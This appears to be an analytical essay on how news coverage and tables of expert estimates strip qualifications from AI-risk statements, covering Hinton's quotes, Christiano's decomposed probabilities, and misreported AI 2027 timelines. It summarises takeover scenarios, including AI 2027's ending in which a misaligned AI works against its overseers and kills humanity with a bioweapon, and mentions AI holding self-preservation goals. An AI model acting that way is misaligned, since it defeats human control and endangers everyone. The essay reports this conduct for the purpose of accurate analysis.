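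The Next Web quoted Hubinger's post about planning in full, but then dropped his qualifications when paraphrasing it. The paraphrase said that Anthropic has no plan and is not on a path to finding one, whereas he had written that it did not *yet* have a plan and was not *clearly* on track. This makes an unfinished job with poor prospects sound like a settled failure. Chen went further by putting "no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" in quotation marks, which hides both the omission of "yet" and the fact that "no" is Chen's word.

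### Geoffrey Hinton's "not inconceivable"

A quotation can also omit the question the speaker was answering. In March 2023 CBS published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. News articles soon quoted him as saying it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. A forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023), transcribes the exchange because those articles often left out its context.

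The interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, told Hinton he could laugh off the next question or not answer it, then asked, "what do you think the chances are of AI just wiping out humanity?", and whether they could put a number on it. Hinton laughed and said it was somewhere between "naught percent and 100 percent". He added, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." He said sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe out humanity, but he was worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible".

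Silva-Braga asked Hinton for a probability, and he declined to give one. "Not inconceivable" means only that extinction is possible, which is compatible with a risk of one in a million or one in two. An article that prints the phrase alone can make his refusal to estimate look like an estimate, and readers will supply their own number. It would be just as wrong to cite the phrase as proof that Hinton thought the risk was tiny, since "That's all I'll say" suggests he may have had more to say.

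In the minutes before the question, Hinton had said that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, though until recently he had expected 20 to 50. He would not completely rule out five. He had also said that President Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons at once if he had them. The forum poster inferred that Hinton was more worried about people misusing AI than about AI not doing what its makers intended, but considered the interview weak evidence of Hinton's views and left open whether Hinton put the risk above 1% or above 10%.

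A fair sentence about the interview is hardly longer than the misleading one: "Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, Hinton gave no figure but said it was 'not inconceivable'." Hinton gave a range of 10–20% only in later statements.

### Research on press releases and headlines

The best-known research on lost qualifications concerns health news. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. About a third of the press releases made claims of cause and effect that went beyond the paper. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

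Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' announcements. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, in which press offices issued some releases with more cautious wording. They found no evidence that cautious wording made releases less likely to be covered, which counts against the common excuse that editors ignore careful claims.

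*How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (2017), an earlier paper by Adams and colleagues, reports experiments in which people rated how strongly headlines claimed that one thing caused another. They rated "makes" and "increases" as strongest, "can" as weaker, and "might" as weaker still, but did not reliably separate "might cause" from "is linked to". Readers therefore notice some qualifying verbs, though not every distinction a scientist would draw, and changing a tentative verb to "can" may make a claim seem stronger to them.

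In September 2026, unlike in health research, no press office stood between Coxon or Hubinger and the reporters, who had the original posts. South First, Forlini, Chen and Williamson all give the right words below an altered headline, which suggests that the qualifications were lost when someone wrote the headline. These examples are not a random sample of the coverage, so they do not show how often this happened.

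### Complaints about the coverage

Some critics think the press inflated the warnings. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accuses it of telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was "poised to kill" everyone on the planet. Bode thinks the story helped technology companies exaggerate what their products can do and drew attention away from harms already happening. Gold objects to the 10% figure itself. He argues that journalists assume it is an expert estimate when they hear it from a safety team's leader, but nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one.

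Gold's objection is a good reason to describe Hubinger's figure as a personal judgement, but not to omit or change it, because a report of what Hubinger believes can be accurate even if he is wrong. The headlines about "soon" and "by 2030" give Bode's complaint some support, but he misreports Coxon when he writes that Coxon's main concern is that software has become sentient, slipped its leash and is considering killing everyone. Coxon's posts describe systems that "will soon be superhuman" and do not mention sentience. According to Zeteo, he told CNN that he feared people using AI to raise its own intelligence, not the abilities of today's models.

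The headline of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a "whistleblower", which was also disputed. The journalist Ian Krietzberg, whom Forlini quotes, replied that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company because he had revealed no non-public information about their practices. The posts reported here support that objection. They contain a general accusation and a report of what colleagues believe, while the word "whistleblower" suggests that Coxon disclosed specific wrongdoing.

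Other people complained that critics were dismissing sincere warnings. The critics usually said that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This weakens the charge against him, though not against people who still work there. Drake Thomas, a current employee, wrote in a post that Zeteo embedded that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were "actually just fucking scared". Axios had spoken to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly worried. It called it reckless not to take them seriously, but admitted that outsiders could not validate such vague warnings.

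A sincere forecast can still be wrong, and a company can profit from a warning that its employees believe. Lambert rejects the forecast without accusing anyone of bad faith. In Interconnects, he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and suspects that life inside the laboratories distorts their employees' judgement. He still calls Coxon genuine, objects to personal attacks on him, and credits Hubinger with being clear about the outcome he meant.

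## Probabilities of catastrophe separated from the question asked

Hubinger said which outcome and which decade his figure covered, so anyone who repeats it can include both. Other researchers' percentages often circulate without the question that prompted them. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100". She answered, off the top of her head, "like 20 percent or something". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book about the danger of superintelligence, prints the question with her answer.

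A list that gave only "Krakovna: 20%" would lead readers to mistake the figure for her estimate of the chance of human extinction. Her estimate of that chance could be much lower than 20%, because a disaster could kill her and spare most people. It could also be higher, because AI might wipe out humanity after she had died of something else.

### An answer from 2011 with a date from 2025

Wikipedia's article on P(doom) collects such figures in a table. In November 2026 it listed 39 people, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% or more. The "Notes" column gives each person's job. Any definition, condition or time limit is in a footnote, and 13 entries have such a footnote. Nine entries have no date.

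The entry for Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, reads "c. 5–50%" and is dated 23 May 2025, but it cites an interview from 17 May 2011. The citation gives 23 May 2025 as the day an editor retrieved the page, and that date seems to have ended up in the wrong column. As a result, Legg's answer looks 14 years newer than it is.

The interviewer, Alexander Kruel, asked 37 experts similar questions from 2011 onwards, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. He asked Legg for the probability of "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI", and explained that "negative" meant human extinction. He also wrote the question as a conditional probability, P(negative consequences | badly done AI).

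Legg said the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a year of something like human-level AI from extinction within a million years. Of the one-year case he said, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

The Wikipedia entry has no footnote, so readers don't see the one-year limit or Legg's "I don't know". They also can't see that Kruel asked only about badly done AI, although Legg may not have kept to that condition in his answer. *If Anyone Builds It* presents the same answer better because it includes the year, 2011, and Kruel's question, although it also gives Legg's present job title.

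Even within Kruel's series, two answers may not be comparable, because the wording of the question varied. *Interview Series On Risks From AI* contains another version, about extinction within 100 years caused by AI that can modify itself and is not provably safe. To avoid confusion, the computer scientist Michael Littman wrote out the conditional probability he thought Kruel meant before answering "epsilon", or almost zero.

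A wrong date matters because people change their minds. According to the table's footnote on Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, his estimate rose from about 20% in 2021 to more than 80% in 2023.

### Remarks that became percentages

Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, appears in the table at 10–90%. In August 2022 he wrote about a hypothetical case in which companies develop transformative AI very soon. He said he didn't have much sympathy for anyone "highly confident" that AI would or would not take over in that case, meaning anyone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%. He was criticising other people's certainty, and his own probability might have been 15% or 80%. Either figure would have been the probability of an AI takeover, which people could survive.

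The table's footnote quotes his remark at length, so a reader who opens it can see all this, but the cell should still show that he gave no figure. SSC Podcast (2023) lists Karnofsky at 50% "on a somewhat related question", so listeners at least know that his figure is for a different question from the others, though they aren't told what he was asked.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is also listed at 10–90%, in his case without a footnote. If Anyone Builds It quotes the exchange, in which the interviewer gave the range first. He said he hadn't spent much time pinning down his own number and guessed that it was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

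In the table these ranges look like one kind of estimate.

| Person | Entry | What the range reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | c. 5–50% | How little he thought anyone knew |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | How much the answer depends on the definition of doom |
| Karnofsky | 10–90% | Which views he did not consider overconfident |
| Leike | 10–90% | An interviewer's rough guess that he shared |

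Other cells replace words with numbers. The entries for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, are both ">0%". The footnotes quote Altman as calling the risk "big enough to take seriously" and Hassabis as calling it "worth researching really carefully". Few people would say either thing about a negligible risk, so ">0%" understates both men's views.

The table lists Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at "<0.01%", with the footnote "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Converting that comparison to a percentage requires a probability for the asteroid and a period of time. Scribner quotes a different comparison from him, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which would allow a much higher number. LeCun plainly thinks the danger is small, but the probability he assigns to it is less clear than the table suggests.

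### Paul Christiano's several answers

The table lists Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, at 50%. It cites, among other sources, a May 2023 newspaper article with a headline about a "ChatGPT creator" giving a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom". A few days before the article, Christiano had published a post that separated several versions of the question. In the comments, he explained that he had quoted some numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them.

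His highest main figure was a 46% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he meant AI able to make human labour obsolete. He reached it by adding three probabilities:

- AI systems take over: 22%
- Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war: 9%
- Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia: 15%

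Christiano gave a lower chance, 20%, that most people die within those ten years. This combines the 9% above with another 11% for deaths caused by a takeover. In the remaining takeovers, most people survive at least the first ten years. A reader who takes "50% doom" to mean that everyone dies therefore overstates Christiano's estimate by a factor of 2.5.

Wikipedia's footnote gives both the 50% and the 20% and says that the outcomes partly overlap. It describes the 20% as the probability of human extinction, which is a little too strong. When a reader asked, Christiano said he meant by this figure that more than half of humanity would be killed.

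Rounding Christiano's 46% up to 50% does no harm, because he wrote that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. He did not recommend deferring even to the one estimate related to his job, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over.

In March 2023, the SSC Podcast's list had given Christiano's estimate as 10–20%, without naming an outcome. That figure and the one in the newspaper headline probably answer different questions, since several of the numbers in his April post fall in or near 10–20%. A reader who took them as answers to the same question would conclude that his estimate had more than doubled in under six weeks. Even people who followed the subject closely had mistaken his position. One commenter, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, had thought that Christiano's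 figure was closer to 20% than to 50%.

### Conditional and overall probabilities

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute, was added to the table in October 2026 at 50%, with a footnote that this holds "if artificial superintelligence is created". His overall probability is lower unless he is sure that someone will create it, or thinks AI would be nearly as dangerous without it. The entry doesn't include his view on either point, so readers can't work out the overall figure.

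Christiano gave two probabilities for a takeover by AI systems that humans build. His 15% takes account of the efforts people will probably make to prevent it. He said the figure would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort. Someone who quoted only the 50% would misreport his forecast by leaving out a condition he didn't expect to be met.

Christiano's public statement in September 2026 was conditional. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "if that happens then most people could die". A report that Christiano expects most people to die would remove both conditions and replace "could" with a forecast.

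A list that mixes conditional with overall figures can put people in the wrong order. Suppose that Dr. Osei, an invented researcher, sees a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if superintelligence arrives before then, and a 1% chance if it does not. She puts the chance of its arriving at 30%. Let S stand for superintelligence arriving by 2050 and C for catastrophe by that year:

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S) = 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.157, or about 16%

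Dr. Lind, also invented, gives 25% as her overall probability, which is higher than Dr. Osei's overall probability. A list that left out the questions would show Dr. Osei at 50% and Dr. Lind at 25%, as if Dr. Osei were twice as worried.

The conversion also works in reverse. If Dr. Lind is 95% sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2050, and also sees a 1% risk without it, her conditional figure is (0.25 − 0.01 × 0.05) / 0.95, or about 26%. So she considers superintelligence about half as dangerous as Dr. Osei does but much more likely to come soon. The two percentages in the list don't show this, and anyone arguing with either of them would need to know it.

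### Yoshua Bengio's 20%

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of modern deep learning, said in July 2023 that he had arrived at "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". According to the table's footnote, two of the inputs to that estimate were a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

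If the second input assumes the first, multiplying them gives more than 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. This is above Bengio's 20%, so the calculation must have included something else. The missing factor would be 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%, if the second input was 50%, and 0.20 / 0.30, or about 67%, if it was 60%. It might be the chance that an attempt to turn AI against humanity ends in catastrophe, but that is a guess, and Bengio may not have calculated his estimate this precisely.

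A careless reader could quote either input to Bengio's estimate as his P(doom). "Bengio sees a more than 50% chance of AI turning against us" sounds like his conclusion, but it leaves out the chance that human-level AI does not arrive in time and the possibility, which he included, that people are the culprits.

His 20% is now more than three years old. In January 2026, Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". It would be wrong to invent a lower percentage for him from this change of outlook. A writer who uses the 20% should give its date and mention the later change.

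Republication has obscured the order of Bengio's statements. On 1 October 2025, Fortune published *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), about Bengio's fear of machines with "preservation goals" of their own. The same story appeared on Fortune's site dated 12 May 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* then said that Bengio had "renewed his warning", although it also said the interview was from October 2025. Someone who saw only the dates would think that Bengio grew hopeful in January and alarmed again by May.

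### Dario Amodei's 25%

The table lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 10–25% with the date 17 September 2025. It cites an Axios report whose headline gives his estimate as a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The New York Times had already reported the 10–25% range in 2023, in a line that reappears in *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"*, the source list for a popular video. The table seems to combine the 2023 range with the 2025 date.

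It also has no footnote explaining what Amodei meant. Things could go really, really badly without human extinction, so if 25% was his total for bad outcomes, his probability of extinction could be far lower.

Axios quotes his phrase accurately in September 2026, but includes it in a list meant to show that influential people had echoed Hubinger's position for years, and Hubinger's position was about the death of everyone. Scribner's version, a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", is a reasonable paraphrase, but readers of an article headed "how AI could kill us all" may well think the figure refers to human extinction.

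### Hinton's two figures in June 2024

Geoffrey Hinton declined to give a number in his CBS interview of March 2023, but he gave two in a question-and-answer session that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published in June 2024. He said he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said a plausible figure that took account of "the opinions of everybody I know" was "sort of 10 to 20%".

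Forecasters call the higher number an independent impression, meaning what a person's own reasoning suggests, and the lower one an all-things-considered view, which also takes other people's opinions into account. An expert can sincerely hold both, and they can be far apart. Suppose her own reasoning gives 60% and nine colleagues each say 5%. If she weights all ten figures equally, her all-things-considered view is (60 + 9 × 5) / 10, or 10.5%.

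Someone who will hear from only one expert should probably prefer the figure that expert has adjusted for other experts' views. Independent impressions are better for combining several experts' opinions, because the adjusted figures already reflect the other experts' views, which would then be counted twice.

Hinton's entry is one of the best in the Wikipedia table because it gives both of his numbers and labels them correctly. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the "more than 50 percent". It accurately describes this as a personal estimate but omits the much lower figure that he gave as more plausible in the same answer. The source list for the popular video also gives only the higher figure. JLW Newsletter (2026) gives only the lower one, 10–20%, when comparing Hinton with Bengio and LeCun.

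Experts can misquote one another too. According to a page for the book If Anyone Builds It, Hinton said earlier in the session that its co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, was "99.999" percent confident of disaster. The page denies that Yudkowsky is that confident and calls it "an insane degree of confidence". Wikipedia's table lists him at more than 95%. A 95% chance of disaster would leave a 5% chance of survival, which is 5,000 times the 0.001% left by Hinton's figure.

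### "Not really, 10% to 20%"

On 27 December 2024 Hinton appeared on the BBC radio programme *Today*. The interviewer asked whether he had changed his analysis of the danger, and he answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Sajid Javid, a former British finance minister and the programme's guest editor, remarked that the figure was going up. Hinton replied, "If anything", and said that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

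The Guardian reported the interview in Milmo (2024), *AI 'godfather' shortens odds on tech wiping out humanity within decades*. "Shortening the odds" is a bookmaker's phrase for treating an event as more likely. The article includes "Not really", which is hard to reconcile with the headline. NDTV called the figure an increase and presented Javid's remark as a question without saying who asked it. Julia Conley wrote for Common Dreams that Hinton believed the chances were growing.

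Hinton's "if anything" gives these reports some support, since it implies that any change in his estimate was upwards. But the case for a real change is weak, because he had already given 10–20% six months earlier. Milmo also compared a new figure for extinction with an old figure of 10% for "a catastrophic outcome for humanity", which is a broader category. Conley dropped this distinction by writing that Hinton had previously seen a 10% chance "of that happening", meaning extinction.

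It is unclear where the time limit came from. Milmo, NDTV, Conley, and HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years* all report a risk within about thirty years, but none of them directly quotes Hinton giving that limit. The interviewer may have included it in a question, or a reporter may have taken it from an earlier statement. The recording would settle the matter, but until someone has checked it, a careful writer should say that news outlets reported a thirty-year limit and should not quote Hinton as setting one.

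HotHardware's headline omits the percentage and keeps the thirty years, the part Hinton is least clearly on record as saying. By October 2025, the thirty-year limit had become part of the standard version of the claim. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) introduces its survey of five experts by crediting Hinton with a 10–20% chance of extinction "within the next three decades", without giving a date for the estimate.

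Hinton kept using similar numbers, but for different outcomes.

| Date | Occasion | Figure | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | METR session | Over 50%, or 10–20% after allowing for others' views | "Existential threat" | None |
| December 2024 | BBC | 10–20% | Extinction, as reported | Thirty years, as reported |
| 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI will "take over" | None |
| July 2025 | Public interview with Nicholas Thompson | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | Twenty years |
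| December 2025 | CNN | 10–20% | AI taking over the world | None reported |

Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports on the CBS interview, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* covers the conversation with Thompson, and Storyboard18 covers the CNN appearance. In September 2026, Axios still gave the 10–20% figure as a chance of extinction.

Hinton gives the same probability for AI takeover and for extinction. If he means both literally, he must think that almost every takeover ends in extinction. He may think so, or he may be using the words loosely because he regards the number as rough. He called it a "wild guess" on CBS and told Thompson that such numbers were "all just gut feelings". A report that gives his percentage without that caution makes him sound surer than he was.

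### Should people stop using P(doom)?

If Anyone Builds It lists many such numbers but objects that a single probability hides whether someone thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or thinks that it can but won't. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of catastrophe whatever governments do. Another thinks the risk is 10% with a strong international effort and 88% without one, and gives such an effort only a 10% chance of happening. The second forecaster's overall figure is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90, or about 80%. The two have the same P(doom), but only the second has a reason to campaign for the effort. The page warns that if the public mistakes the second view for the first, high numbers could discourage people from preventing a preventable disaster.

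Listeners may also misunderstand what a stated probability means. Axios points out that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while hardly anyone would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The Spectator quotes a rule, loosely credited to Pascal, that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding "should say 50 per cent". A 50% that comes from this rule reflects ignorance, and it depends on how the speaker lists the alternatives. Someone who gives equal odds to extinction, survival under AI control and survival without AI control will put extinction at 33% with no new evidence.

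The case for giving numbers is that phrases such as "not inconceivable" or "a real risk" are worse, because nobody can tell from them whether two people disagree. Christiano wrote that his figures were best guesses, meant to communicate what he believed and not to pass for the output of a calibrated model. One commenter learned from them that his own view was closer to Christiano's than he had thought. Numbers can also reveal inconsistencies, such as the one between Hinton's figures for takeover and extinction, which an interviewer can then ask about.

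Forecasts that state only a minimum, such as "at least 10%", need particular care. A comment in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objects that, although such forecasts are easier to defend, they don't tell readers the actual estimate and leave them "anchored to the lowest number". The ">0%" beside Altman and Hassabis is an extreme case, because neither man's words suggest a number near zero.

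The objections apply most strongly to the label and to lists that print percentages side by side. They are much weaker against a sentence such as "In April 2023 Christiano put the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and called this a best guess", which, unlike "Christiano: 50%", is specific enough for a reader to dispute. Where the original question is lost, the honest course is to report that the person gave a figure and did not say, or nobody recorded, what it was a probability of.

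## Forecast dates assigned to people who did not give them

Minsky denied having told *Life* to expect a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. The dispute over the scenario *AI 2027* is about what its authors meant by the year in the title, not about who wrote it or which year it names. In January 2026, they published a correction naming five news outlets that they thought had misreported their meaning.

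### What *AI 2027* describes

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo set up after leaving OpenAI, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. His co-author Eli Lifland summarises the plot in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, then speed up the research that produces their successors, which are superintelligent by December. Staff at the leading company notice signs that its AI is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down.

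The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race continues, robots build up a huge industrial base in 2028 and 2029, and in 2030 the AI uses a bioweapon to kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down, changes its methods and keeps its AI on humanity's side. The authors thought the race ending was more likely.

Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Many of the details were individually unlikely. He recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, because any specific guess about them would probably be wrong.

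The scenario's summary, which a forum user named Manuel copied from the website, is easier to misread. It predicts that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact "over the next decade" and then introduces the story as "our best guess about what that might look like". The firm prediction covers a decade, but a hurried reader could easily apply "best guess" to every date in the story.

### An apocalypse in April 2027

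The business magazine Inc. made the largest error. Its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens with the claim that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". Nothing in the scenario's plot fits that date. Superintelligence arrives eight months later, and the deaths come in 2030, in one of the two endings. The scenario was published in April, which may be why the article gives that month.

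The Guardian's article was much more careful. The version that ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* places the killing "by mid-2030" and in "one possible ending". TechCentral.ie then wrote that one possible outcome was the end of humanity "by the mid-2030s", which is about five years later.

The AI Futures Project's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, sorts the mistakes into three kinds and lists the outlets that made each kind.

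| Mistake | Outlets named |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors were confident of a milestone in 2027 | Guardian, Inc., Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old most likely year with a new figure based on medians | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Presenting Lifland's model settings as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

Inc. clearly deserves the charge of false confidence. The Guardian deserves it less, because it told readers that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. But the same article says Kokotajlo has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and a reader who remembers only that phrase will think he had set a date for doom.

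### The most likely year and the halfway year

"Most likely" is a weaker description than it sounds. An invented forecaster, Dr. Marsh, spreads her probability for the arrival of AGI like this:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
| Later or never | 43% | – |

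Dr. Marsh gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other single year, so 2027 is her modal year. Her median year is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Although 2027 is her most likely year, "Dr. Marsh predicts AGI in 2027" credits her with a prediction she thinks has an 80% chance of being wrong.

Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape. A war, a strict law or a hard technical problem could delay AGI by decades, but it can't arrive earlier than today. The long tail of late dates makes the median later without changing the mode.

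If a newspaper reports Dr. Marsh's 2027 one year and her 2030 the next, readers will conclude that she has pushed her forecast back three years, even if she has not changed any number in the table. The AI Futures Project complained about this kind of comparison. According to the correction, The Washington Post made it twice, comparing the old modal year with the output of a new model and with the medians Kokotajlo had given in a post on X.

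Kokotajlo and Lifland had changed their minds, but less than the coverage suggested. The medians below come from the correction, and Lifland gave the later modal years on AXRP.

| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | Start of 2035 |
| Most likely year, both men | About 2027 | About 2028 or 2029 |

Kokotajlo's median moved two to three years later, and his most likely year moved one or two years later. But Inc. reported that he had moved his superintelligence forecast from 2027 to 2034, a delay of seven years. The Guardian contrasted the early 2030s with 2027 as if 2027 had been the group's expectation, but a few lines later it quoted Kokotajlo as saying, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published".

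### One author's settings, another author's name

The 2034 date seems to have come from a website. In December 2025 the group released a forecasting model that visitors could run with different assumptions. The page opened with Lifland's settings, which a note at the top left identified as his. Journalists took the result for Kokotajlo's view. Lifland told AXRP that this was probably because Kokotajlo is better known.

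The two men's forecasts differed enough for this to matter. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. That matches Lifland's median of 2032 for the "Automated Coder" milestone, but Kokotajlo's was late 2029, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Inc. credited the 2034 date for superintelligence to Kokotajlo by name, although the correction doesn't list Inc. under this mistake.

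The figure on the page was not strictly Lifland's forecast either. It was the model's output with every setting at its median, which can differ from the median of the model's outputs. Take a toy model that adds up two stages of work, each of which lasts 1, 2 or 9 years with equal probability. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the model run on median settings gives 4 years. But there are nine equally likely combinations, and five of them come to 10 years or more:

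2, 3, 3, 4, **10**, 10, 11, 11, 18

The median is 10 years, two and a half times the figure a visitor would see on the screen. Lifland also adjusts the model's results by hand before calling them his forecast. In January 2026 he put AGI a year and a half earlier than the model's result and the Automated Coder a year and a half later.

For a similar reason, it is a mistake to subtract one of Lifland's medians from another. His median for the gap between the Automated Coder and AGI was about a year and a quarter, although his medians for their arrival, 2032 and 2035, are three years apart. Writing that Lifland expects AGI three years after automated coding would credit him with a forecast he did not give, even though both dates are correct.

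### Arrival is not extinction

Most of the January headlines were about the end of humanity, but the forecasts that had changed were about coding, AGI and superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described a "Leading AI Doomsayer" rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End". The Guardian noted that the new forecast contained no guess for when AI might destroy humanity, and Inc. said that Kokotajlo now didn't know if or when it would. Both remarks imply that the authors had once forecast such a date and later withdrew it.

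AI 2027's race ending has a misaligned AI kill all humans in 2030, but that year was not meant as a precise forecast. When the interviewer on AXRP asked why the AI waits two years after becoming superintelligent, Lifland answered that the authors had no strong feelings about the number, and added, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing." They did believe that people in the story would have lost their last chance to regain control by about the end of 2027. They were unsure whether a misaligned AI would kill all humans. Lifland put the chance at under 50%, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

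Each step from capability to extinction lowers the probability. Suppose Dr. Marsh gives a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 2027, a 60% chance that an AGI built that year would lead to an AI takeover, and a 50% chance that AI would kill everyone after taking over. Her probability that AGI arrives in 2027 and leads to extinction is then 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 6%, and the deaths could come years later.

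Making Kokotajlo sound relaxed would be equally wrong. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview with him, writes that he expects the default course of events to lead to AI takeover and human extinction, and that he puts the odds of the better future he hopes for at roughly 25–30%. "Kokotajlo fears that AI will probably wipe out humanity" is a fair report of that view, but adding "in 2027" would make it false.

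### How quickly the right date goes out of date

The correction includes a history of Kokotajlo's medians. In 2018 his median was about 2070. By the end of 2022 it had moved to 2027, where it stayed until early 2025. Lifland, who compiled the list, inferred the earliest entries from other numbers. For 2018 he had only Kokotajlo's estimate of a 30% chance by 2040, which he thought "maybe means something like 2070 median". Some later entries are for slightly different events, such as a "point of no return" or the automation of 99% of remote jobs. Lifland labels all of this, but a reader who copied only the years would leave it out.

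From the publication of *AI 2027* the record is closer together.

| Date of statement | Kokotajlo's forecast | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median 2028 | AGI |
| August 2025 | Median end of 2029 | AGI |
| November 2025 | "Around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" | AGI |
| January 2026 | Median December 2030 | AGI |
| April 2026 | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Automated Coder |
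| August 2026 | 50% before 2029 | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Superhuman AI Researcher |

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. The second update converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

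All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything, their usual definition of AGI, will arrive before 2028. That range is the group's, so readers cannot infer Kokotajlo's own estimate from it.

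Anyone who writes in December 2026 that Kokotajlo has pushed back his timeline is describing the change from January, and his latest change moved it earlier. Saying that he has returned to predicting AGI in 2027 would also overstate his view, because he and his coauthors are most confident about AI researchers, and their probability range for AGI starts well below 50%.

### The authors' share of the blame

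The AI Futures Project conceded that comparing the old mode with a new median was an easy mistake, "since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It has since changed the model's website to open with Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

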